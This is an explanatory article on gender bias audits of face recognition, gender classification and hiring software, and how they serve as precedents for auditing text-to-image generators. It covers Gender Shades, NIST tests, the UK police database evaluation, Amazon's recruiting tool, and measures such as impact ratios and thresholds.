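# Gender bias audits of face recognition and hiring systems as precedents for auditing image generators

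## Three kinds of system and what a bias audit measures

A gender bias audit is a structured test of whether a computer system's results differ between women and men. The best-known audits tested commercial programs that analyse photographs of faces and commercial programs that help employers sort job applications. More recently, researchers have run comparable tests on text-to-image generators such as DALL-E, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which make pictures from written prompts. For example, a generator given the prompt "a photo of a surgeon", which doesn't specify a gender, may produce pictures that nearly all show men.

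Researchers who audit generators often cite the older audits as precedents. In *Context Matters*, a framework for auditing gender bias in generated images, Luna, Wu and colleagues (2026) point to "alarming gender biases" in facial recognition and recruitment. They infer from such cases that generators could reinforce gender inequality at scale once companies build them into content production. How well the analogy works depends on what goes into each system, what comes out, and what an auditor can count.

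### What goes in and what comes out

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "face analysis" as the umbrella term for any software that takes in face images and returns an output. Gender classification and face recognition are both types of face analysis, but they do different jobs.

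Gender classification takes one photo and returns a label, male or female. Its developers fix the possible labels in advance. Face recognition checks whether two photos show the same person. The software finds the face in each photo, uses a neural network to convert each face into a list of numbers, and compares the two lists to produce a similarity score. The operator sets a threshold, and a score at or above it counts as a match.

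Face recognition can wrongly match photos of two different people (a false positive) or fail to match two photos of the same person (a false negative). Raising the similarity score required for a match, called the threshold, reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Most operators use one fixed threshold for everyone, so a group whose members tend to score higher when compared with other people will have more false positives. The consequences of an error depend on how the system is used. A false negative may keep someone out of their own phone until a second attempt. Grother and colleagues note that a false positive in a search for passport fraud could lead to a false accusation, detention or deportation. A gender classifier labels faces instead of matching them, so its only possible error is a wrong label.

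People use "facial recognition" loosely for both face recognition and gender classification. Grother and colleagues complained that writers kept citing two studies of gender classification as evidence against face recognition, which those studies had not tested. The sentence in Luna and colleagues is an example, because its reference for "facial recognition" is Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of gender classifiers. NIST later split its testing programme to make the scope clearer. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, tests of identity verification now run under the name FRTE and tests of other image analysis under FATE.

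A hiring tool takes in a job application and returns a score, a rank, a recommendation or a rejection. New York City has enforced a law on bias audits of such tools since July 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guide to the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgment. This includes tools used for early screening as well as for the final choice. The law does not cover software that searches résumé banks or invites people to apply, because the people it finds have not applied for a specific position.

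A text-to-image generator returns one of the many pictures that would fit a prompt. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the design that current generators share. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, which guide a second network. In the common "diffusion" type, this network starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a compressed image remains. A decoder then expands this into the full picture. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so the same prompt may produce a woman on one run and a man on the next.

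An auditor can therefore learn almost nothing from one picture. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) ran four neutral prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", 400 times each on two commercial generators, producing 3,200 pictures. A neutral prompt may name a role or activity, but no gender. Auditors can use pictures made this way to calculate an output share, which is the percentage of pictures that show people who look like women, or like men.

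To test face recognition software or a hiring tool, an auditor starts with photos or applications from women and from men and compares the results. A neutral prompt for an image generator includes no people to group by gender, so gender appears only in the output, and someone has to judge it from the picture. Balestri draws the same contrast: auditors of face recognition ask whether the system recognised a face correctly, while auditors of a generator ask which faces it produces when nobody has specified any.

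### What an auditor counts

The simplest measurement is the disaggregated error rate, which the auditor reports separately for each group. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) show in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* why an average is not enough. If a test set has 90 cases from group A and 10 from group B, a system that gets every A case right and every B case wrong has an overall accuracy of 90% but an accuracy of zero for group B.

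Separate figures for women and men can hide a gap in the same way. Suppose an auditor tests a gender classifier on 100 photos, 25 each of lighter-skinned men, lighter-skinned women, darker-skinned men and darker-skinned women. The classifier mislabels eight photos, all of darker-skinned women. Its error rate is 8% overall, 16% for women and 16% for darker-skinned people, but 32% for darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women are an intersectional subgroup, a group defined by two or more traits together. The idea goes back to the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, whose work showed that Black women's experiences differ from those of women overall and from those of Black people overall.

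An error rate needs a right answer to count errors against. Where there is none, an auditor can compare the results themselves. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, use the demographic parity gap, the difference between a system's average prediction for two groups:

Δ = | E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0] |

Here f(x) is the system's prediction for a person x, A records which group the person belongs to, and E is the average over that group. If a hiring tool advances 30% of women and 50% of men, the gap is 20 percentage points. Auditors of hiring tools usually report the ratio of the two rates, called the impact ratio, which here is 0.6. The formula doesn't apply to an image generator given a gender-neutral prompt, because the input includes no person x with a gender. The auditor has only the share of generated images that show each gender,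 and must find something to compare it with.

### Who makes an audit, and with what access

In the broad sense, a bias audit is any structured test of whether a system's results differ between groups, whether the system's owner, a hired auditor or an outsider runs it. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI oversight in Europe, sorts audits by the auditor's ties to the developer. The developer runs a first-party audit itself, a contractor runs a second-party audit, and an organisation with no contract with the developer runs a third-party audit. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), on policy in the United States, reports a narrower convention, in which a third-party auditor is someone engaged specifically for the audit, typically with standards set beforehand. That definition excludes work by academics and journalists.

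Barocas and colleagues avoid the word "audit" for what they describe, noting that in other industries it means an official examination with agreed responsibilities that covers procedures and documents as well as outputs. New York City law defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor. The auditor cannot work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct financial interest in either, but a vendor may arrange for an independent auditor to examine its tool.

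The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it affects how far the precedents can be relied on. Outsiders conducted many of the best-known evaluations, and Barocas and colleagues think their independence makes the results more credible. Development teams know their own systems far better but seldom publish what they find. Barocas and colleagues also regard most of the famous evaluations as exploratory. A conclusive evaluation would have to account for every other factor that affects performance, such as lighting or pose in a photograph, which is hard.

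Outside auditors usually have only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and observe outputs. *Access Denied* (2025) contrasts this with grey-box access, where the auditor can see some of the model's inner workings, and white-box access, where the auditor can inspect the whole model and train it further. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, also describe "outside-the-box" access to such things as training data, documentation and the developer's internal test results. They argue that black-box testing leaves too much unexamined, and that readers cannot properly interpret an audit unless they know what access the auditor had.

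Black-box testing can still be strong when the tester controls the conditions. NIST's face tests are black-box (Hanaoka, 2025, *FATE*), but developers submit their algorithms to NIST, which runs them on photo collections it keeps private.

Access to a system's internals may matter less for measuring a disparity than one would expect. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with parity gaps of varying size. They then trained neural networks to estimate each gap from between 4 and 100 queries, with varying access to the classifier's internal layers. The number of queries and the size of the estimating network improved accuracy more than access to the internals did. Access was decisive, however, for detecting when a developer answers an auditor's query with the response to some other input. These classifiers took five numbers as input and learned from synthetic data, so the result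 is only suggestive for an image generator. It does fit the intuition that an auditor can count outputs without internal access, and needs that access mainly to find out where the outputs come from or whether they are genuine.

### Allocative and representational harm

A disparity matters because of the harm it does to people, and the literature distinguishes two kinds. Allocative harm is the loss of a job, a service or liberty, as when a hiring tool gives a qualified woman a low score and nobody interviews her. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) credits Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach with bringing the idea into machine learning.

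Representational harm comes from how a system depicts a group or leaves it out. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, cite the example of a search engine that returns more images of men than of women for the query "doctor". They stress that this kind of harm affects all members of a group by lowering the group's standing, rather than falling on specific individuals.

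The two sorts of harm do not correspond exactly to the kinds of system. Katzman and colleagues count binary gender classification itself as a source of representational harm, because it treats gender as visible and limited to two categories. A generated picture can also be used in a decision, as in the case Luna and colleagues discuss, where investigators use a generator to draw a suspect from a witness's description.

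### The three systems side by side

The comparison comes down to four questions, and the answers for a generator assume an ordinary use, with no police investigation attached.

| | Face analysis | Hiring tool | Text-to-image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a correct answer? | For face recognition, yes: two photos show the same person or they do not. For gender classification, the label on the test photo serves as the answer. | Seldom. Nobody observes how a rejected applicant would have done the job. | Not for a neutral prompt. If the prompt names a gender, the picture can match it or fail to. |
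| Is an identifiable person affected? | Yes, the person in the photo. | Yes, the applicant. | Usually not. The person in the picture does not exist. |
| Is there a decision? | Often, for face recognition: admit, refuse, investigate. For gender classification, it depends on the use of the label. | Yes: advance, rank or reject. | Not in the picture itself. |
| Is there an accepted standard? | For measuring and reporting differences in face recognition, yes. | In the United States, an old one that is losing official support. | No. |

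For face recognition, the international standards body ISO has published requirements for estimating and reporting how performance varies across demographic groups (ISO, 2024). They cover biometric enrolment and recognition, so a gender classifier that only labels faces seems to fall outside them.

For hiring, the main American reference has been the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. They explain how employers can justify a selection procedure that puts one group at a disadvantage. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that their framework is inconsistent with Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The federal personnel office then removed references to them from its regulations, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, intends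 to rescind its guidelines too. The National Law Review gave November 2026 as the projected date for final action, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. New York City's law prescribes what an auditor must calculate but does not require an employer to take any particular action on a bad result.

Image generators have no comparable document, and Luna and colleagues observe that the field lacks even a standard definition of gender bias. Smith and colleagues found that most studies either report a skew or measure the distance from an ideal, such as equal numbers of women and men, without a rule for how much distance is too much. If 70% of the pictures for a prompt show men, an auditor can't pass or fail the generator until someone sets a target and a tolerance.

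## Audits of face analysis and face recognition

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial gender classifiers, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, in April and May 2017. Writers on AI bias have cited the audit ever since.

### Gender Shades

Researchers already knew that gender classifiers tend to be less accurate on women. In 2015 NIST had reported that nine algorithms were between 1.8% and 12.5% less accurate on female faces than on male ones. NIST also used country of origin as a proxy for ethnicity, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. Buolamwini and Gebru wanted to find out how well classifiers performed on darker-skinned people, and whether this differed between women and men.

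The two existing photo collections examined in Gender Shades were little help for the audit because they included few darker-skinned women. IJB-A, a US government benchmark, had 500 people, of whom 79.6% were lighter-skinned and 4.4%, or 22 people, were darker-skinned women. Adience had usable photos of 2,194 people, of whom 86.2% were lighter-skinned and 7.4% were darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Parliamentarians are public figures, and government websites post their photos under permissive licences. All six countries ranked high for women's share of seats, and their populations mostly have skin near the darkest or lightest end of the human range. The benchmark was 21.3% darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3%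 lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men.

"Gender Shades" classified skin using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer and which runs from type I, the lightest, to type VI. It used skin type rather than race because people of one race can have very different skin, and because racial categories vary from country to country. Three annotators, including the authors, labelled the portraits, and a surgical dermatologist supplied the definitive skin types. The paper then grouped types I to III as "lighter" and types IV to VI as "darker", since judgements from a photo can easily be off by one type. Confusing types III and IV would still put a person in the wrong group, but the choice of countries makes such borderline cases less common.

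The annotators judged each parliamentarian's gender from their name, titles such as Mr or Ms, and photo, so the label records whether people perceive the parliamentarian as a man or a woman. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that two categories cannot capture the complexities of gender or address transgender identities. They used two because the products did, and none of the companies documented whether its labels meant gender identity or biological sex. The annotators also had evidence from outside the picture, which nobody has for a person in a generated image.

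The percentages below are the share of each group that the classifier labelled wrongly.

| Classifier | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates from 20.8% to 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the people in the test but accounted for 61% to roughly 72% of the mistakes.

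The Face++ results are the best argument for looking at intersectional subgroups. The product's error rate was 16.5% for darker-skinned people and 4.7% for lighter-skinned people, but it did very slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men. The 16.5% is an average across darker-skinned men, for whom it made almost no errors, and darker-skinned women, for whom it was wrong on more than one face in three. An auditor who compared only skin types would have missed this difference and concluded that the product had trouble with dark skin in general.

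The paper appears to swap the names of two measures, which matters to anyone reusing its tables. It defines the error rate as one minus the "positive predictive value". For women, that term usually means the share of "female" labels that are correct, while "true positive rate" means the share of women whom the classifier labels female. The paper's figures fit together only if the two names are swapped. For Microsoft, it reports a positive predictive value of 89.3% and a true positive rate of 96.5% for women. If 89.3% is really the share of women labelled correctly, Microsoft's classifier got about 506 of the 566 women right. On the same reading, it labelled about 18 men female, so about 506 of its 524 "female" labels were correct. Within rounding, that is the 96.5% the paper reports as the true positive rate.

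This correction leaves the well-known error rates unchanged, because they measure what most readers think they measure. The swap does affect the "false positive rates" in the same table and the paper's remark that the Face++ rate for women is more than 13 times the rate for men.

A more serious worry is that skin colour and country nearly coincide in the data. Almost 97% of the European parliamentarians had lighter skin, and all of those from Senegal and Rwanda had darker skin. The European portraits also generally had higher resolution and less variation in pose. A classifier that made more errors on poor photos would therefore have appeared less accurate on dark skin, even if skin colour itself had no effect.

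Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and sharp. Of the 437 members, 346 were darker-skinned and 91 were lighter-skinned. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. No other subgroup had an error rate above 5.7%. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so even zero errors in that group would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap in all three products.

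*Gender Shades* concludes that photo quality does not fully account for the differences in error rates, but it does not conclude that skin colour itself causes the errors. Darker skin may go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, which the companies did not disclose. The paper predicts higher error rates on everyday photos, because the official portraits it used are well lit and show people facing the camera. The figures describe the products of spring 2017, and the vendors had released new versions before a 2018 retest.

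### How the mix of people changes the average

A product's overall error rate depends on who is in the test set as well as on the product. It is the average of the subgroup error rates, weighted by each subgroup's share of the test set. For IBM on the parliamentarians:

0.213 × 34.7 + 0.250 × 12.0 + 0.233 × 7.1 + 0.303 × 0.3 ≈ 12.1%

Now keep IBM's four error rates and change only the mix of people, to match the older IJB-A benchmark:

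0.044 × 34.7 + 0.160 × 12.0 + 0.202 × 7.1 + 0.594 × 0.3 ≈ 5.1%

The same software now seems to make fewer than half as many mistakes, although it still misclassifies more than a third of darker-skinned women. The same substitution lowers Microsoft's error rate from 6.3% to 2.2% and Face++'s from 10.0% to 3.3%. The calculation isolates the effect of the subgroup mix. It does not predict how the products would have scored on IJB-A, because the photos in IJB-A vary more in pose and lighting and the subgroup error rates would probably have been different.

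Buolamwini and Gebru give the example of a face recognition system whose developers reported 97.35% accuracy on LFW, a collection of celebrity photos. Other researchers had estimated that the people in LFW were 77.5% male and 83.5% white, and the developers did not break down accuracy by race or gender. A buyer could not have told from the overall accuracy whether the system worked well for Black women.

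Auditors of image generators have to watch for a similar problem when they average over prompts. If the generator draws men for most of the occupations on an auditor's list, changing the list will change the average even though the generator is the same. Reporting results for each prompt avoids this, much as reporting results for each subgroup does.

### NIST's study of face recognition

Gender Shades did not test face recognition, so its error rates cannot show how often recognition software confuses one woman with another. Grother and colleagues raised this objection but did not dismiss the concern about bias. They measured whether recognition had disparities of its own and published the results in December 2019.

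NIST's audit was far larger than Gender Shades, running 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from US government mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Official records supplied each person's sex and age, so nobody had to judge gender from a face. The mugshot records also included race. For the other photos, NIST used country of birth as a substitute for race and restricted the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

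The study found that false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

Women had more false positives than men across algorithms and sets of photos. Race or region had a larger effect. On the high-quality application photos, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common for Eastern Europeans, but a number of algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. According to NIST's news release on the study, searches of a whole database produced more false positives for African American women.

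Some of the most accurate search algorithms, however, had no detectable differences in false positives. It is therefore hard to generalize about whether face recognition is biased against women, and Grother and colleagues told owners to find out about the particular algorithm they use.

The Security Industry Association, a trade group, stressed that false match rates were low in absolute terms (SIA, 2020). Only four of the 116 algorithms that NIST tested on one set of mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any group. In one example NIST cited, the rate was 0.025% for Black men and 0.1% for Black women.

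Those rates are low for a phone that compares its owner's face with one stored photo. They are less reassuring in a search, which may involve a comparison with everyone in a database. If each comparison has an independent chance *f* of a false match, the chance of at least one false match among *N* people is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

If a database held 1,000 people of the same sex and race as the person in the photo, then at the rates in SIA's example, a search for a Black man who is not in the database would have a 22% chance of returning someone else. For a Black woman, the chance would be 63%. An operator would then choose a stricter threshold. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the page for its continuing tests, cautions that the formula behind these percentages does not fit every algorithm, because some do not search by making a series of separate comparisons, so NIST also tests searches directly.

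### Why both error rates need the same threshold

Grother and colleagues complained that most reports on demographic differences gave only false negative rates. Many academic studies made the subtler mistake of comparing the groups at different thresholds.

Using one match threshold for everyone can produce different error rates for men and women. Suppose a company sets the threshold at 0.80, and women's scores run slightly higher than men's overall. The software might wrongly match 10 in 10,000 pairs of different women, compared with 1 in 10,000 pairs of different men, but miss 2% of true matches for women and 3% for men.

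A researcher wants to compare false negatives fairly, and so adjusts the threshold separately for each group until both have a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. The threshold stays at 0.80 for men but has to rise to, say, 0.86 for women, and at these settings the software misses 5% of true matches for women and 3% for men. The researcher therefore reports equal false positives, and more false negatives for women. But the company's system uses 0.80 for both groups, and its female users have ten times as many false matches as its male users and slightly fewer missed matches.

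The company usually cannot set a separate threshold for each group. If it could, the researcher's method would be reasonable. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides last updated in December 2025, explains that a system generally cannot reconfigure itself according to who is in the photo. A useful audit therefore gives both error rates for each group at the one threshold the operator uses. A reader who saw only the false negatives in the invented example would think that the system served women better.

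For some uses, one of the two error rates hardly matters. If impostors almost never try to get through a door, false negatives are the only errors people will notice. Police investigators sometimes set the threshold to zero, so that every search returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50. A search for someone who is not in the database then always returns 50 wrong candidates, whatever that person's sex or race. Grother and colleagues point out that the algorithm's differences in false positives then stop mattering, and the outcome depends on how well the human reviewer can tell the candidates apart. They cite evidence that people can be poor at this and that their performance varies with sex and race.

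### NIST's results since 2019

NIST still accepts new algorithms and updates its results. In its one-to-one tests for false positives, it compares photos of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Such pairs are harder to tell apart than random strangers, who often look nothing alike. NIST calculates the ratio of women's to men's false match rates in each of 25 combinations of region and age, then takes the geometric mean of the 25 ratios. This prevents differences in the ages or origins of the women and men tested from being mistaken for a difference between the sexes.

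NIST also needed a way to summarise a disparity across many groups. One measure, which the ISO standard on demographic differences now requires, divides the highest group error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, so equal rates give 1. If four groups have 1, 1, 1 and 16 false matches per 10,000 comparisons, the geometric mean is 2 and the measure is 8. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported that in 2022 nearly all algorithms scored between 1 and 2 for false negatives, but scores for false positives ranged from just over 6 to more than 300.

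The largest gaps appear when sex, age and region combine. Verihubs, a company that sells identity checks, quotes an example from NIST's 2022 report. At a threshold that wrongly matched 1 in 25,000 pairs of Polish men aged 35 to 50, the software wrongly matched about 1 in 35 pairs of Nigerian women aged 65 and over, a rate roughly 700 times higher. Because the two groups differ in all three traits, the gap can't be attributed to gender alone.

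The December 2025 slides cover searches of a database of about 350,000 people, with women and men from four regions. In searches for women who were not in the database, one algorithm was about 200 times as likely to return a false match for an East Asian woman as for an Eastern European woman, and about 19 times as likely for a West African woman. For another algorithm, no group's false match rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

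NIST warns that these figures partly reflect who was in the database. The database held about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 Eastern European women and 11,000 West African women, so a search for an East Asian woman had many more chances to hit a lookalike. If false matches come mainly from a person's own group and rise in proportion to its size, a rough correction to the size of the Eastern European group reduces the 200 for East Asian women to about 60 and raises the 19 for West African women to about 50. West African women, who seemed much better off than East Asian women, would then be in nearly the same position. Gender Shades raised the same problem of the mix of people in the data, which here affects the database that the software searches.

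In September 2026, Singal reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that different algorithms now led NIST's one-to-one rankings but the demographic disparities remained. Accuracy has nonetheless improved a great deal. In slides from 2026, Grother describes the gains as broad and durable, and names the continued use of old algorithms as a risk. British police are one example of such use.

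### The UK Police National Database

Police across the UK use face recognition to search the Police National Database for people they cannot identify, usually from CCTV, phone or doorbell footage. They run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million photos of people police have detained, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reported that the database ran version 5.5 of software from the company Cognitec when the current version was 5.9, and that Cognitec said its upgrades had greatly reduced bias.

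The Home Office commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, which describes the method in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The 401 volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets, and they stated their own gender and ethnicity. NPL used their photos to search a database of about 180,000 real custody photos, with equal numbers of women and men from each of three ethnic groups. The volunteer was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent in 3,914, where any match was a false positive.

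With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The results were less reassuring at two thresholds, on a scale where higher values are stricter.

At a setting of 0.9, the software produced no false positives but found only 91.9% of the volunteers who were in the database. It found 98% of Asian, 91% of White and 87% of Black volunteers. NPL listed no significant difference between women and men at this setting.

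At a threshold of 0.8, false positives appeared at a rate of 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men, and 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The rate for women was about two and a half times the rate for men overall, but about 25 times among Black people. The combined rate of 5.5% for Black people is far from the rate for either women or men. The Face++ average for darker-skinned people had the same problem eight years earlier.

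Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at some settings. If NPL spread its searches evenly over the volunteers, about 800 were for white women, and a rate one hundredth of the 9.9% for Black women would amount to a single false positive. One more would have halved the ratio. The comparison with Black men is more reliable, at roughly 58 false positives for Black women against two for Black men, although repeated searches for the same 60 women are not independent evidence.

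The person at risk from a false positive here is the lookalike in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the CCTV picture. NPL makes this point in its assessment of fairness and adds that some groups may be more likely than others to appear on a list of candidates.

Wilding and Boffey, writing for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, obtained documents that show how the police responded to the findings. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the disparities but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

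It is hard to know how much useful information the police lost, because the two percentages do not separate correct possible matches from wrong ones. In NPL's test, searches at a threshold of 0.9 still found more than nine in ten of the people they should have found. But NPL's photos were mostly sharp and well posed, and a strict threshold would probably reject more true matches from poor CCTV footage. DESIblitz quoted the council's lead for the database as saying that the council had not taken the decision lightly and had made it to protect the public.

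The Home Office and the council would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using. According to the Home Office's summary, the chance of returning a true match at the operational setting is more than 99%. NPL got only 91.9% at a threshold of 0.9, so the police were presumably using a lower one. We don't know whether it was as low as 0.8, so NPL's figures for Black women may overstate or understate the rate in practice.

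The public learned of the bias in December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) from the ICO, the data protection regulator, deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Wilding and Boffey found that Home Office tests in 2022 had already shown more false positives for women than for men. The APCC, the association of police and crime commissioners, said it seemed clear that police had started using the technology without adequate safeguards.

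The Home Office had by then bought a replacement from Idemia, and NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a much better result on the same photos. At thresholds from 3,052 to 3,981 on Idemia's own scale, the software found every volunteer who was in the database and returned no false positives, so error rates did not differ between groups.

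That finding applies to a range of settings, and differences reappeared outside it. At a much stricter threshold of 7,727, the software found 96.4% of men and 93.6% of women, and 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women. NPL notes that scores shift with photo quality and that operators may have to adjust the threshold. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, police can also change the settings later as a matter of operational policy. Given the 2024 reversal, a good result at one threshold is reassuring only to the extent that police are committed to using that threshold.

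The Home Office's main defence of the old system was that trained people check every possible match and look for other evidence before anyone acts. As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knows how many people officers had questioned because of a false match. In the United States, FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests by March 2026, mostly of Black people.

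The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how the checks worked. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of the inspectorate's November 2026 report. Inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead that needed further enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers had relied too heavily on matches.

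## Audits of hiring systems

Auditors can seldom check hiring software against a correct answer, so they either compare how many women and men get through or submit the same application under a woman's name and a man's. The most famous example of gender bias in hiring software reached the public through a news story rather than either of these methods.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

In October 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had built a program to rate job applicants and then abandoned it. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. They said a team had been working since 2014 on software that would score applicants from one to five stars. One said the goal was an engine that would take in 100 résumés and return the five people to hire.

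Amazon's team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past applicants' résumés. The training data covered ten years of applications, mostly from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the scores for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The software marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It also marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges.

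Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to those terms, but other words can stand in for gender. The models gave little weight to skills common among IT applicants, such as writing code in various languages, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Suppose "executed" appears on 30% of men's résumés and 10% of women's, and the software adds half a star for it. Men then gain 0.15 stars on average and women gain 0.05, even though the word doesn't refer to gender. Finding every such word among 50,000 is much harder than neutralising "women's".

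Very little else is public. The Reuters story gives no selection rates, no estimate of how many stars an applicant lost for the word "women's", and no account of what the models learned to predict. The last omission matters because a résumé can resemble past applications without resembling a good employee's. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied solely on them. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any woman was denied a job because of the tool.

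Besides being biased, Amazon's software often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and the company shut the project down when its results were close to random. The case is good evidence that a hiring tool can learn bias from old applications, but it provides no measurement that an auditor could compare with one from another system.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest way to measure a disparity is to count who gets through. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the employer or the software selects, whether for a job or only for the next stage. The impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the most selected group:

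impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 women and 300 of 1,000 men, the selection rates are 20% and 30%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.20 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 0.67. Under the "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 suggests that the procedure may unlawfully disadvantage the group and should be investigated. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, describe it as a rule of thumb. The ratio alone does not prove or disprove discrimination. The rule comes from the 1978 federal guidelines that the US government is now abandoning, but auditors still use 0.8 as a reference point.

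The ratio does not account for sample size. If a tool selects 6 of 30 women and 9 of 30 men, the ratio is again 0.67, but selecting two more women would raise it to 0.89. Even if the tool treated women and men alike, a gap at least this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. With 1,000 applicants of each gender, such a gap would almost never occur by chance.

A more awkward problem is that women and men may apply for different jobs. Imagine that a company uses one tool for two jobs. For the first job, the tool selects 10% of the women and 10% of the men, and for the second it selects 50% of each. If 800 women and 200 men apply for the first job, and 200 women and 800 men apply for the second, the combined figures look like this:

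| | Women selected | Men selected |
|---|---|---|
| First job | 80 of 800 | 20 of 200 |
| Second job | 100 of 200 | 400 of 800 |
| Both jobs | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) |

The combined impact ratio is 0.43, well below the four-fifths threshold, although the ratio for each job is exactly 1. Conversely, equal selection rates may conceal a bias against women if the women who apply are better qualified than the men. The ratio also leaves out anyone who never applied, perhaps because the advertisement put them off.

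The result depends on whether the auditor counts acceptances or rejections. If a tool passes 99% of men and 90% of women, the impact ratio is 0.91, well above the threshold. But the tool rejects 10% of women and 1% of men, so a woman is ten times as likely to be rejected. An early screening stage that passes most applicants can easily produce figures like these.

### Paired tests of résumés

To rule out other differences between applicants, an auditor can run a paired test, which compares the software's results for two versions of one résumé that differ only in the name or another signal of gender. If the results differ and the software's answers don't vary at random, the change caused the difference. Auditors of image generators use a version of this test in which they change the gender word in a prompt.

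Economists first used paired résumés to test human employers. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that fictitious applicants with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks in Boston and Chicago than applicants with Black-sounding names. Researchers have since applied this method to language models, which some employers use to read applications.

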